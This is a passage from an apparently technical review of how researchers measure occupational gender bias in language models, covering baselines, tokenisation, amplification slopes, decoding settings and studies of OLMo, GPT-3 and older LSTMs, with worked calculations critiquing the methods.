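|---|---|---|
| The [occupation] was a | −1.11 | 3.0 |
| The competent [occupation] was a | −2.14 | 8.5 |
| The incompetent [occupation] was a | −1.15 | 3.2 |

The −1.11 includes the base rate, so it doesn't show how strongly GPT-3 associated particular jobs with men. The effect of *competent* is more informative because it can be compared with the neutral context in the first row. Adding the word multiplied the male-to-female ratio by about 2.8. Adding *incompetent* barely changed the ratio, so the increase can't simply be the effect of adding any adjective about ability. Each result comes from one word in one template, and another word for ability might have given a different result.

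Microsoft and Nvidia ran a similar test on Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model they described in 2022. They used 323 occupations and the words *male*, *man*, *female* and *woman*. Male words were more likely for 78% of the occupations, and the average log ratio was −0.77, or about 2.2 to 1 in their favor. The developers cautioned that the result was not directly comparable with GPT-3's because the occupations and template differed.

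DeepMind's 2021 tests of its Gopher models support that caution. They covered 76 occupations and six models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. For each occupation, the researchers added up the probabilities of a set of female words and of a set of male words, then took the logarithm of the ratio. Measured bias fell slightly as the models grew when the sentence began *The [occupation] was a*, but not when *is* replaced *was*. It was much lower when the researchers used only *female* and *male*, without words such as *mother* and *guy*. Overall, they found no consistent relationship between size and bias. So the gap between −1.11 and −0.77 could come from the choice of words as easily as from the models.

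The studies also averaged differently. OpenAI kept the signs, so its figure measures whether a model favours men overall. DeepMind used absolute values, so its figure measures how far occupations lean in either direction. In the largest Gopher model, 34.2% of the occupations leaned female, by 0.52 on average, and the rest leaned male, by 0.74 on average. These figures imply a signed average of about −0.31 and an unsigned average of about 0.66.

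Newer models don't necessarily lean male. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to write about workers whose gender the prompt left open. A separate model identified each character's gender, with 90.5% accuracy on a check with known answers. In all but the most male-dominated of the 15 occupations, OLMo 3 made a larger share of the workers women than United States employment figures show. The base version, trained only to predict text, already favoured women by this standard. Later training to follow instructions raised the odds of a female character further, to 3.14 times the base version's odds in the final model. Gadhia and colleagues compared the model with the workforce, while OpenAI compared male words with female ones, so a model could favour women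 by the first standard and men by the second.

### When the model splits words into pieces

When a model builds *receptionist* from *reception* and *ist*, the logarithm of the ratio between two openings becomes a sum over the pieces. Suppose *reception* has a probability of 0.0004 after *She is a* and 0.0001 after *He is a*, and *ist* then has a probability of 0.9 in both cases:

ln (0.0004 / 0.0001) + ln (0.9 / 0.9) = 1.39 + 0 = 1.39

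If a model splits *policewoman* and *policeman* after *police*, both words have the same first piece, so any preference between them shows up only in the probabilities of the second piece. Comparing only the first piece of each word is quicker but can miss such a preference completely.

Multiplying the probabilities of a word's pieces does not always give the probability of the word, because the same pieces can begin a longer word. For example, a model can add *ry* to *nurse* to make *nursery*. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) derives the correct calculation for different ways of marking word boundaries. If the last piece of a word carries an end marker, multiplying the pieces' probabilities is enough. If a space at the start of the next word marks the boundary, the researcher also has to account for the probability that a new word begins. If *nurse* has a probability of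 0.010 and there is a 90% chance that the word then ends, the probability of the whole word is about 0.009. In a paired test, this adjustment cancels out if it is the same after both openings.

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) also found, mostly in small English models, that a model gives a string of letters significantly more probability when it stores the string as one piece than when it splits it. The effect grows during training. It should largely cancel out when a test compares *doctor* after *He is a* with *doctor* after *She is a*, because the pieces are identical. It may not cancel out when a test compares two gendered words. If *congressman* is one piece and *congresswoman* is two, the male word has an advantage unrelated to the occupation.

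### Objects, verbs and people who merely walk past

Most paired-sentence tests attach the stereotyped word to the person in the sentence. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) asked whether that connection is necessary. They collected 124 things with a gender stereotype, such as a cosmetics store, rugby and calculus. In one set of sentences a person engages with the thing (*Someone shopped at a cosmetics store*), and in the other it is only nearby (*Someone walked past a cosmetics store*). Each sentence has a control without the stereotyped thing, such as *Someone was walking down the street*.

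After each sentence, they added up the probabilities of *she* and *female* and of *he* and *male*, including versions with a capital letter or a leading space. They then subtracted the control, much as in the correction for a neutral context:

shift = ln [P(female) / P(male)] after the test sentence − ln [P(female) / P(male)] after the control

They reversed the sign for things associated with men, so a positive average always means a shift towards the stereotype:

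| Model | Person engages with it | It is only nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.66 |

An average shift of 0.66 means that a thing that was only nearby almost doubled the odds of the stereotyped gender. The effect was stronger for things associated with women. When the thing was only nearby, their shifts ranged from 0.81 to 1.02, compared with 0.08 to 0.55 for things associated with men.

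The table covers only base models. The versions tuned to follow instructions gave these words almost no probability at that position, so the researchers instead asked them about the person's gender and sampled their answers. Across nine models of both kinds, a nearby thing associated with women raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%.

The controls, things with no stereotype such as a coffee shop, also moved the models slightly towards female words when they were only nearby, by 0.11 to 0.23. This mostly cancels out in the averages but may account for part of the stronger effect for things associated with women. Some of the "nearby" sentences also carry a little real information about gender. For example, people who see rugby highlights on television may well be mostly men. A spam email about knitting seems less likely to reveal the recipient's gender.

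Chen, West and Gonen found the same pattern in sentences that don't involve gender stereotypes. Given *Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is*, all nine models tended to produce foods more closely related to koalas than they did without the first sentence. In four of them, the effect was stronger when the two sentences were about different people than when they were about the same person. This weakens a common reading of the paired-sentence test, that a higher probability of *he* after *The mechanic said that* reflects a guess about the mechanic. The higher probability could partly come from a looser association between *he* and any text that mentions mechanics.

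Sabir and Sharma looked for bias in words other than the occupation. They built 837 sentences like the one about the chef, each with an occupation, an object such as *recipe* and a verb such as *crafted*. When they replaced the occupation with *someone*, GPT-2 XL's male share across the dataset fell from 51% to 40%. Either the model associated the remaining words with women, or it preferred *her* at the end of such sentences regardless of those words.

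To separate objects from verbs, they adjusted the probability of each pronoun by its similarity to the word of interest:

score = p(pronoun | sentence)^(1 − similarity)

The similarity comes from a separate set of word embeddings. At a similarity of 0.5, a probability of 0.01 becomes 0.1, so the embeddings can easily outweigh the language model. Sabir and Sharma conclude that objects lean female and verbs lean male. All five sets of embeddings they tried give a female majority for objects, between 53% and 64%. For verbs, three give a slight male majority and two a slight female one, so the conclusion about verbs depends on the choice of embeddings.

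## Measuring against a baseline, and whether models exaggerate their training text

A word bias score measures how far a word is from having no association with gender. Researchers can also compare a model's description of lawyers, for example, with lawyers in real life or with the description in its training text. These three comparisons can give different answers for the same model.

### Three baselines

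Suppose a model writes stories about lawyers, and 40% of the lawyers in them are women. Suppose also that women are 40% of the lawyers in the workforce and 25% of the lawyers in the training text.

| Baseline | Share of women it calls for | The model's 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal association | 50% | 10 points too male |
| Workforce | 40% | No bias |
| Training text | 25% | 15 points more female |

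Equal association is the easiest baseline to apply because it requires no outside data. It also suits anyone who thinks a model shouldn't guess a person's gender from their job. Researchers can apply it with or without adjusting for the base rate. If female words make up 30% of all the gendered words the model produces, a 40% female share for lawyers is higher than expected. The adjusted word bias score is ln [(40/60) / (30/70)], or 0.44, which leans female even though most of the lawyers are men.

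The argument for the workforce baseline is that society isn't evenly split by gender, so an accurate description of it won't be either. In *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) argue for reporting comparisons with both an even split, which they call normative, and the workforce, which they call descriptive. The main difficulty is that official statistics cover occupations but not words such as *crying* or *leadership*. They also differ between countries that share a language, so there is no single correct baseline for an English model. And accuracy may not be what people want. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) warn that matching the workforce can make existing inequalities seem natural.

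Comparing a model with its training text isolates what the model itself contributes. A model amplifies bias when its associations with gender are stronger than those in the text. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that this notion of bias doesn't depend on any prior view of what parity requires. But a model can copy a very unequal text and show no amplification. Researchers also need access to the training text, which companies seldom allow.

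The baselines can also give different results on real data. In text from OLMo 7B, an open model released in 2024, the healthcare support jobs *caretaker* and *support worker* were on average about two percentage points from an even split between women and men, compared with about one point in the training text. The model therefore looks almost unbiased by the first and third baselines, but by the second it underrepresents women, because they hold a disproportionate share of caregiving jobs in the United States.

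### Scoring models against the census

Touileb and colleagues took lists of occupations and the share of women in each from the statistics agencies of France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a program to build sentences in which a person has one of these occupations, and hid the word for the person. They then compared the probabilities that ten models, all of them masked, gave to female and male words in the gap, such as *she* and *the uncle*.

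Their normative score is the percentage of occupations that a model splits roughly evenly, with each gender between 45% and 55%. Their descriptive score is the percentage that the model puts in the same category as the official statistics: mostly female, mostly male or balanced. These are the results for the American list:

| Model | Normative score | Descriptive score | Part from mostly female jobs | Part from mostly male jobs |
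|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 17.25 | 43.29 | 39.93 | 0.95 |
| BERT Large | 12.46 | 48.88 | 40.09 | 7.02 |
| RoBERTa | 0.15 | 42.81 | 42.81 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa Large | 0.31 | 42.81 | 42.81 | 0.00 |

A model can get a respectable-looking descriptive score by answering "female" for nearly every job. Neither RoBERTa model matched any mostly male job, and both split almost no jobs evenly, so they must have put nearly all the mostly male jobs on the female side. A program that always answered "female" would score the percentage of mostly female jobs on the list. That percentage is probably 42.81, since two models of different sizes both scored exactly that. If so, BERT beats a constant answer by only half a point, and BERT Large by six. A correlation between the model's shares and the official ones would be a better test, because a constant answer has no correlation with the official shares.

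A model can differ from the workforce by shifting every occupation towards one gender or by exaggerating the differences between occupations. Van der Linden and colleagues measured the two effects separately in more than 1.5 million worker profiles from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, covering 41 American occupations. They fitted a line relating the model's log odds of a gender to the workforce's. The height of the line at a typical occupation shows the shift, and a slope above 1 shows exaggeration. With a slope of 2 and no shift, for example, an occupation that is 70% female in the workforce would be 84% female in the model's profiles, and one that is 30% female would be 16% female.

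All four models exaggerated the gender divide between occupations, mostly by giving nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender. Another study, *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), had ten models write stories about workers in 106 occupations. The median share of men was below 20% for every model, compared with 47% in the American workforce and 57% in people's ratings of how male each job seems. Neither result shows that models exaggerate their training text, because the comparison is with workers or with people's beliefs about them. A model could exaggerate the gender divide in the workforce by copying text that already did so.

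### Amplification in image labelling

The idea of amplification comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, who studied programs that label photographs. One program had to name the activity in a picture and the person doing it. For each activity, the researchers calculated the share of pictures with a woman and the share with a man:

b(activity, gender) = c(activity, gender) / [c(activity, woman) + c(activity, man)]

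For each activity, they then found which gender had the larger share in the training pictures and subtracted that share from the same gender's share in the program's labels for new pictures. Women were the cooks in about 67% of the training pictures of cooking and in 84% of the program's labels. The average increase was 5.0 percentage points over 212 activities, and 3.6 points for a second program that labelled objects.

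Amplification appeared in 46% of the activities and 66% of the objects. The increase was larger, at 7.2 points, for activities in which one gender already made up more than 70% of the training pictures. Some activities shifted much more. For example, men were 40% of the people serving in the training pictures but 12% in the labels.

These figures count only the program's top choice for each picture. If a picture of a cook is blurred and the program assigns a 60% probability to the cook being a woman, the label is *woman*, and the other 40% is not counted. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (Jia, Meng and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis using the probabilities themselves. The average amplification was 3.2 points in the probabilities and 9.7 points in the top choices, so most of it came from reducing each prediction to a single answer.

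The remaining 3.2 points need another explanation, since training should make the probabilities match the data. Jia and colleagues suspect overfitting, where a model learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. As their model overfitted, it put more and more of its probability on its top choices. They left a proper test to later work.

### Sampling and choosing the likeliest word

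The same distinction applies to generated text. Suppose *he* follows *The engineer said that* in 70 of every 100 cases in a training text, and *she* in the other 30. A well-fitted model then gives *he* a probability of 0.70. The share of *he* in the generated text depends on how the program picks words:

| Method | Share of *he* |
|---|---|
| Sampling at a temperature of 1 | 70% |
| Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 | 77% |
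| Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 | 84% |
| Always taking the likeliest word | 100% |

Sampling at a temperature of 1 should therefore roughly reproduce the associations in the training text. The match won't be exact, because the model has to generalise, may be overconfident and conditions on its own earlier output. But these problems don't necessarily push every word away from neutral, whereas always choosing the most likely word does so whenever one gender is more likely than the other.

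*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on German-to-English translation by comparing sampling with beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence. Where the correct translation contained *she*, sampling produced it 35% of the time and beam search 4%. For *her*, the figures were 33% and 2%. Beam search did better than sampling on male pronouns.

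This comparison is confounded because the researchers trained the beam-search model for much less time, to give both systems the same translation quality. A second experiment avoids the problem by using only fully trained models. Beam search and low temperatures again exaggerated the lead of whichever pronoun was more common. In English this was *he*, but in German it was *sie*, which means *they* and *you* as well as *she*.

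Since Bordia and Bowman sampled at a temperature of 1, their word-level models are a fair test of whether training itself amplifies bias.

### The amplification slope

To measure amplification, Bordia and Bowman calculated each word's bias score in the training text and in the generated text, and fitted a straight line through the pairs:

score in generated text = β × score in training text + c

The amplification slope, β, should be 1 if the model reproduces the associations in its training text. A value above 1 would mean that the model exaggerates them, and a value between 0 and 1 would mean that it weakens them. The constant c accounts for any general shift towards one gender. Unlike the mean absolute bias, the slope shows whether words lean towards the same gender in the training text and the model's output, which is why Bordia and Bowman recommend it.

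For the untreated models and the fixed ten-word window, the slope was 0.40 for the Penn Treebank, 0.29 for WikiText-2 and 0.22 for the Daily Mail. With the unlimited window, the slopes were 0.38, 0.15 and 0.29. If the slope is 0.40 and c is 0, a word that is 2.7 times as common near female words as near male words in the training text (a score of 1) would be only about 1.5 times as common in the generated text. Taken at face value, these slopes mean that the models considerably weakened the associations in their training text.

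The mean absolute bias was also lower in the generated text than in the training text for all three corpora. Bordia and Bowman nevertheless describe their results on amplification as mixed.

### How noise lowers the slope

A slope well below 1 can appear even when a model has learned every association correctly. The reason is that the training scores contain noise, since many words co-occur with gendered words only a few times. In this invented example, the true score of each word is 0.5 or −0.5. Chance adds or subtracts 0.6 in the training text, and the model reproduces the true scores exactly:

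| Word | True score | Score in training text | Score in generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| dancer | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| pilot | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| plumber | −0.5 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Both sets of scores average 0, so the slope is the sum of the products of each pair divided by the sum of the squared training scores. The products sum to 0.55 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.55 = 1.00 and the squares to 1.21 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 1.21 = 2.44, which gives a slope of 0.41. That is almost the same as in the Penn Treebank, although this model hasn't weakened any bias. The most extreme training scores are extreme partly because of chance variation that doesn't recur in the generated text.

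In general, if T is the variance of the true scores and E is the variance of the noise in the training scores, a model that reproduces the true scores has an expected slope of:

β = T / (T + E)

Noise in the generated scores scatters the points up and down around the line but doesn't change the expected slope. In the table above, T is 0.25 and E is 0.36, so the slope is 0.25 / 0.61, or 0.41. In the Penn Treebank, the training scores have a standard deviation of 1.00, so their variance is also 1.00. A slope of 0.40 would need 60% of that variance to be noise. By the standard error formula for word scores, a word that co-occurs three or four times with each gender has this much noise, which is plausible in a corpus of under a million words.

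The argument assumes that the model learns general patterns and not chance patterns in its training text. A model that memorised the text would reproduce both, and its slope would be 1. So a low slope may partly reflect good generalisation rather than a reduction in bias.

The published figures also show how loosely the two sets of scores are related. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations, so the correlation can be recovered:

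correlation = β × (standard deviation in training text) / (standard deviation in generated text)

| Corpus | β | Standard deviation, training | Standard deviation, generated | Correlation | Slope with the texts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Daily Mail | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

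These correlations are approximate because Bordia and Bowman removed outliers before fitting the line, and the standard deviations may cover a different set of words. Squaring the correlations shows that the training scores account for only about 9% to 19% of the variation in the generated scores.

The last column gives the slopes for predicting the training scores from the generated ones. These are also far below 1. A weak correlation explains the low slopes in both directions, so a slope below 1 doesn't prove that the model weakened the associations in the text. If it did, the reversed slope would prove that the text weakened the associations in the model, and both can't be true.

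Noise may not be the whole explanation. WikiText-2 is about twice as long as the sample of generated text, so its scores should be less noisy, yet they are more spread out. Either the model weakened some associations, or the training figures include rare words that seldom appeared in the generated text.

Researchers could help to settle this by scoring a second sample of human writing from the same source and fitting the same line to it. If the slope for human writing were also 0.40, the model's 0.40 would not indicate any weakening. They could also split the training text in half and correlate the scores from the two halves. A correlation of 0.25 would imply that 2 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25), or 40%, of the variance in the whole text's scores is real. Dividing the slope of 0.40 by this proportion gives a corrected slope of 1. Bordia and Bowman report neither check.

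This problem affects the workforce comparison much less. Van der Linden and colleagues took their employment figures from a large national survey, and each occupation had at least 50,000 workers. With so little noise in the baseline, a slope above 1 is fairly good evidence of exaggeration. Any remaining noise would make the slope too low.

### A word-level model that did amplify

Qian and colleagues found a clear increase in bias with their Daily Mail model:

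| | Training text | Generated text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw bias | 0.340 | 0.531 | 56% |
| Normalised bias | 0.213 | 0.282 | 32% |

They write that Bordia and Bowman also showed amplification, which doesn't match the mixed results those authors report or slopes that never exceed 1.

The larger increase, in raw bias, is harder to interpret because raw bias also reflects how often a text mentions men. Qian and colleagues give the ratio of male to female words only for the generated text, so it is unclear whether the model exaggerated a surplus of male words in its training text or copied it.

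Normalised bias adjusts for that surplus but not for the difference in length between the training sample (8.25 million tokens) and the generated text (5 million). The chance level is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of text, so it should be about 28% higher in the generated text. If the scores were all noise, the difference in length alone would raise the score from 0.213 to 0.274, which is nearly the whole observed increase.

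Another of their results shows that the scores can't be all noise. They also trained models on text to which they had added a gender-swapped copy, and one of these produced a normalised bias of only 0.145 in the same amount of generated text. The chance level for 5 million tokens is therefore probably no higher than 0.145, or 0.113 for the longer training text. On a bell curve, squared averages add up in the same way as variances, so the noise can be subtracted:

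training text: √(0.213² − 0.113²) ≈ 0.18

generated text: √(0.282² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.24

This still leaves an increase of about a third, so the difference in length doesn't explain the result. The calculation is rough because the words that pass the cut-off of 20 co-occurrences vary between texts. How the text was generated could matter more. Qian and colleagues don't state the sampling temperature, and a temperature below 1 would produce amplification by itself.

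The two studies may not contradict each other. Qian and colleagues measured the average size of the scores, which can rise even if the biased words are different from those in the training text. The slope measures whether the training text's associations persist in the model. A model could have a slope below 1 and a higher average bias if it added many new associations.

### Example words that all became more biased

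Bordia and Bowman's tables of example words seem to show strong amplification. All 120 words listed, from WikiText-2 and the Daily Mail, have more extreme scores in text from the untreated model than in the training text. *Chatted* rises from 0.03 to 1.83 and *businessman* goes from −0.19 to −1.81, while *makeup* rises only from 1.60 to 1.63.

These words can't be typical, because the average size of the scores fell in both corpora. If each word were equally likely to move either way, the chance of all 120 becoming more extreme would be about 1 in 10³⁶. The researchers must have selected words partly for their high scores in the generated text, which favors words whose scores rose by chance.

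Selecting words this way also makes it look as if treating the model reduces its bias. For the 14 female-leaning words from WikiText-2, the average score was 0.52 in the training text and 1.34 in text from the untreated model. It fell to 0.55 in text from a model trained with a moderate penalty on gender information. But the mean absolute bias over the whole vocabulary was 0.70 for both models. The penalty seems to have had no overall effect at this strength, and the scores for the 14 words fell mostly because they were unusually high in the untreated model's text. Choosing the words from the training text alone would have avoided this.

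### Comparing OLMo with its training text

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of amplification in a language model's text. The study used OLMo 7B because the model's developers had published its training text, Dolma, a collection of about three trillion tokens. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers retrieved 100,000 documents that mentioned it and counted the gendered words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. *Homemaker* had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

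They then had the model continue 23 openings for each occupation, such as *On a typical day, the plumber*. Thirteen were neutral, five flattering and five unflattering. With four sampling settings and 50 responses for each combination, this came to about a million texts. Two other versions of OLMo, tuned to follow instructions, brought the total to over 3 million.

Amplification was measured as the share of women in the model's output minus their share in the training text, averaged over occupations. A negative result means the model's output has a smaller share of women, which usually makes the bias worse because most of these occupations already lean male. The base model averaged −8.5 percentage points. The share of women fell in 21 of the 22 occupational sectors, all except cleaning. This looks more like a general shift towards men than an exaggeration of the differences between jobs.

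Percentage points can hide the relative size of a change. In construction, the share of women fell by only 7.3 points, but it started at about 13%, so it roughly halved. Among healthcare practitioners, it fell by 12.6 points from a much higher starting point. On a logarithmic scale, like that of the word bias score, the change in construction is larger.

Part of the base model's shift may come from the counting. In the training text, Thaler and colleagues counted every gendered word in a sentence that mentioned the occupation. In the output, they counted each text once, and only if all its gendered words were of the same gender. An invented set of 100 texts, with two gendered words in each, shows the effect:

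| Texts | Female words | Male words |
|---|---|---|
| 60 about men | 0 | 120 |
| 20 about women | 40 | 0 |
| 20 about both | 20 | 20 |

Counting words gives a female share of 30% (60 of 200), while counting only the single-gender texts from the same set gives 25% (20 of 80). Discarding mixed texts tends to increase the majority's share, so in occupations that lean male, the increase would look like amplification.

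The sampling settings may also contribute. Three of the four settings favoured likely words, either by using a temperature of 0.7 or by excluding the least likely words. Thaler and colleagues found that the settings and openings explained less than 3% of the variation in the share of women. But that share varies so much between occupations that a shift of a few percentage points could still account for less than 3% of the variation. Comparing both sides by the same rule, at a temperature of 1, would give a firmer answer.

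### Matching the prompts to the training data

Even an identical counting rule isn't enough if the prompts differ from the training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied this with Stable Diffusion, a program that produces images from descriptions. They compared its pictures of people in 62 occupations with training pictures whose captions mentioned the same occupations. Their measure was how far the percentage of women was from 50 in each set:

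amplification = |% women in generated pictures − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

The apparent amplification averaged 12.6 points, but the prompts never stated gender, while some of the training captions did. Captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated it, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The fair comparison is therefore with training pictures whose captions also leave gender out. Women were 25% of all the training pictures of engineers, but 10% of those whose captions left gender out and 10% of the generated pictures.

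| Training captions compared | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Captions that don't state gender | 8.7 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.8 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.4 points |

When Seshadri and colleagues instead used the training captions themselves as prompts, the amplification was minimal.

Written text probably has the same problem, since people write *female engineer* more readily than *male engineer*. A count of gendered words near *engineer* includes these phrases, but a model continuing *The engineer works* may be imitating sentences that don't specify gender. The data for OLMo would then overstate the share of women that a faithful model should produce, and the model would seem to amplify a male bias.

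### Models tuned to follow instructions

Tuning reversed the direction of the change in OLMo. In the first tuned version, which was trained on example answers, the share of women averaged 10.5 points higher than in Dolma. In the second, which was also trained on people's preferences between answers, it averaged 27.1 points higher. Part of the gap between these versions and the base model may come from different prompts, because the tuned versions received requests such as *Describe a specific person who is a plumber*. The two tuned versions received the same prompts, so the difference between them is better evidence that the later training increased the share of women.

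Thaler and colleagues also calculated how far each occupation was from an even split between women and men. The average distance was 0.25 in Dolma, 0.35 in text from the base model, 0.21 for the first tuned version and 0.25 for the second. The second version was therefore as far from an even split as the training text. Because this measure ignores direction, it doesn't show that many occupations had switched from a majority of one gender to a majority of the other. For example, women made up about 19% of architects and engineers in Dolma and about 70% in the model's output.

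In the newer OLMo 3, the increase that Gadhia and colleagues found also came in stages. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage of tuning, 2.77 times after the second, and 3.14 times in the final model. The base model was again given different prompts from the tuned versions, which all shared the same ones. The text used for the first stage of tuning doesn't explain the increase, because in most of the 15 occupations studied, the majority of workers it mentioned were men.

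The increases in the older OLMo were also uneven. In its second tuned version, women gained about 52 points in the life and social sciences but only 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair. A model can therefore reverse the overall imbalance in its training text and still keep much of the text's division between men's and women's jobs.

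## Tracing a model's associations to its training text

If a model associates *doctor* with men, the reason may be that its training text mostly described doctors as men. Researchers have tested such explanations in two ways. Some correlate the gender bias scores of many words with counts from the training text. Others change the text, retrain the model and see whether the scores change. Correlations are easier to obtain, but they can't show which feature of the text produced a score, because many features vary together. Retraining can show this if researchers change only one feature at a time.

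### How the associations form

Van der Wal and colleagues trained their small Wikipedia LSTM three times, each for 40 epochs (complete passes through the text), and measured its bias for 54 occupations. They computed the scores from the network's input embeddings, not from next-word probabilities or generated text. The model uses the same embeddings to read and predict words, so they should affect its output, but an association may be stronger or weaker in the embeddings than in the probabilities.

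At each saved stage of training, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell female words from male ones by their embeddings, using 82 pairs such as *he* and *she*. On words held back for testing, it was right about 85% of the time by the end of the first epoch and 93% after three epochs. Most of the gender information ended up in a single position in the embeddings, which they call the gender unit. A classifier that used only this unit started at chance and reached about 90% after four epochs.

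| Phase | Period | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Formation | First 30% of epoch 1 | The position with the most gender information keeps changing |
| Consolidation | Up to about epoch 3 | One position takes over, and other words gradually line up with it |
| Specialisation | The remaining epochs | The gender signal in that position grows stronger |

In the formation phase, the best predictor of an occupation's bias score was how often the occupation occurred in the training text. This is probably because training adjusts the embeddings of common words more often, so they move away from their random starting values sooner. *Nurse*, which is about twelve times as frequent as *receptionist* in this text, acquired its female lean earlier.

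Word frequency then became a worse predictor, and co-occurrence a better one. About halfway through the first epoch, the difference between an occupation's PMI with male words and its PMI with female words became a better predictor than either PMI alone. This difference is the word bias score with its sign reversed. Scores from a barely trained model may therefore reflect how common words are more than how often they appear with male or female words.

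### Correlations with the workforce

Van der Wal and colleagues also compared the text and the model with US employment figures. In this table, a positive correlation means that the statistic is higher for occupations with more men. The intervals are the standard ones for a sample of 54 occupations.

| Statistic from the training text | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 0.11 | −0.16 to 0.37 |
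| PMI with male words | 0.12 | −0.16 to 0.37 |
| PMI with female words | −0.23 | −0.47 to 0.04 |
| Male PMI minus female PMI | 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.55 |

Only the last interval excludes 0. The researchers conclude that female words are more informative about an occupation's workforce than male words are, but the intervals are too wide to confirm this.

The correlation for the model's embeddings rose to about 0.4 during the consolidation phase and stayed there. The model had no access to employment figures, so it must have learned this pattern from the text. Van der Wal and colleagues argue that the model learns from more than simple co-occurrence. That is plausible, but with 54 occupations, the gap between 0.4 and 0.33 is too small to demonstrate it.

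Valentini and colleagues found a much higher correlation, 0.69, between co-occurrence scores and employment in the full English Wikipedia. Their text was larger, which makes the counts less noisy, and they used a different list of occupations. Some of the employment figures in the LSTM study also seem to describe different jobs from those in an encyclopaedia. In those figures, women make up 97.5% of pathologists, presumably speech-language pathologists, and 5.7% of painters, presumably house painters rather than artists. Mismatches like these lower the correlation even if the model has learned the text perfectly.

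### From embeddings to sentences

An association in the embeddings matters more if it affects how the network processes a sentence. To test this, van der Wal and colleagues took 276 templates such as *A man is playing the guitar*, replaced *man* with *woman* or an occupation, and compared the network's internal state after each version. An occupation leans male on this measure if the state after its sentence is more similar to the state after the sentence about a man than to the one about a woman. At the end of training, these scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with the embedding scores.

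They then removed gender information from the embeddings. The method finds the direction that best separates female words from male ones, removes it from every word's embedding, and repeats the process on what remains. Three rounds substantially reduced the bias in the sentence comparison with little increase in perplexity, but further rounds made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Since the researchers changed only the embeddings, the drop in bias shows that the embeddings cause some of the bias in the internal states.

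The removal also showed that the gender unit mainly separates female words from all others, while information about male words lies mostly in the other positions. One round of removal sharply reduced the female bias in the embeddings, but the average male bias increased. In the sentence comparison, the first round reduced male bias more than female bias, and the researchers could not explain why. Averaging over all 54 occupations would hide these opposite changes.

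### Masculine as the default

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found a related asymmetry in Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM. They split each prediction into contributions from earlier words and from intercepts, which are fixed numbers the network adds regardless of context. In the final step, the intercept is 7.75 for *he* and 6.09 for *she*. The difference of 1.66 multiplies the odds of *he* over *she* by about 5.3. *He* is nearly four times as frequent as *she* in the training text, and this difference in frequency could account for most of the effect.

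They also gave the model sentences such as *The father likes the woman, because* and checked whether *he* or *she* was more probable next. This measure does use output probabilities. The table shows how often *he* was more probable, with 500 sentences behind each figure:

| People in the sentence | Words such as *father* and *bride* | Stereotyped jobs such as *doctor* and *nurse* |
|---|---|---|
| Both male | 100% | 100% |
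| Male, then female | 58.6% | 94.6% |
| Female, then male | 37.0% | 88.8% |
| Both female | 1.2% | 84.6% |

When both people were women by definition, the model almost always favoured *she*. When both had jobs stereotyped as female, it still favoured *he* in 84.6% of the sentences. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model treats male as the default and switches to *she* only with strong evidence, rather than that the training text mostly describes nurses and housekeepers as men. The intercepts inside the network also favoured *he*, in 85% to 98% of sentences, even without the intercepts in the final step.

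A model's default need not be the more common form in its training text. The same model defaults to singular verbs, although the plural forms in the test were over five times as frequent in that text. This count may include infinitives, which look the same as English plural verbs such as *greet*, so the mismatch may be less surprising than it seems. Even so, a male default is weak evidence about how a text describes any particular occupation.

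### Balancing the training text

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of the text directly, by changing it. Their method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds a copy of the training text in which female and male words are swapped, so *She is a nurse* gains the partner *He is a nurse*. If c(w,f) and c(w,m) are a word's co-occurrences with female and male words, the new counts are equal:

new c(w,f) = c(w,f) + c(w,m) = new c(w,m)

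A word with 60 female and 240 male co-occurrences ends up with 300 of each. Female and male words also become equally common overall, so every target word has a word bias score of 0. The method removes both the associations and the difference in base rates, so it can't show which mattered more.

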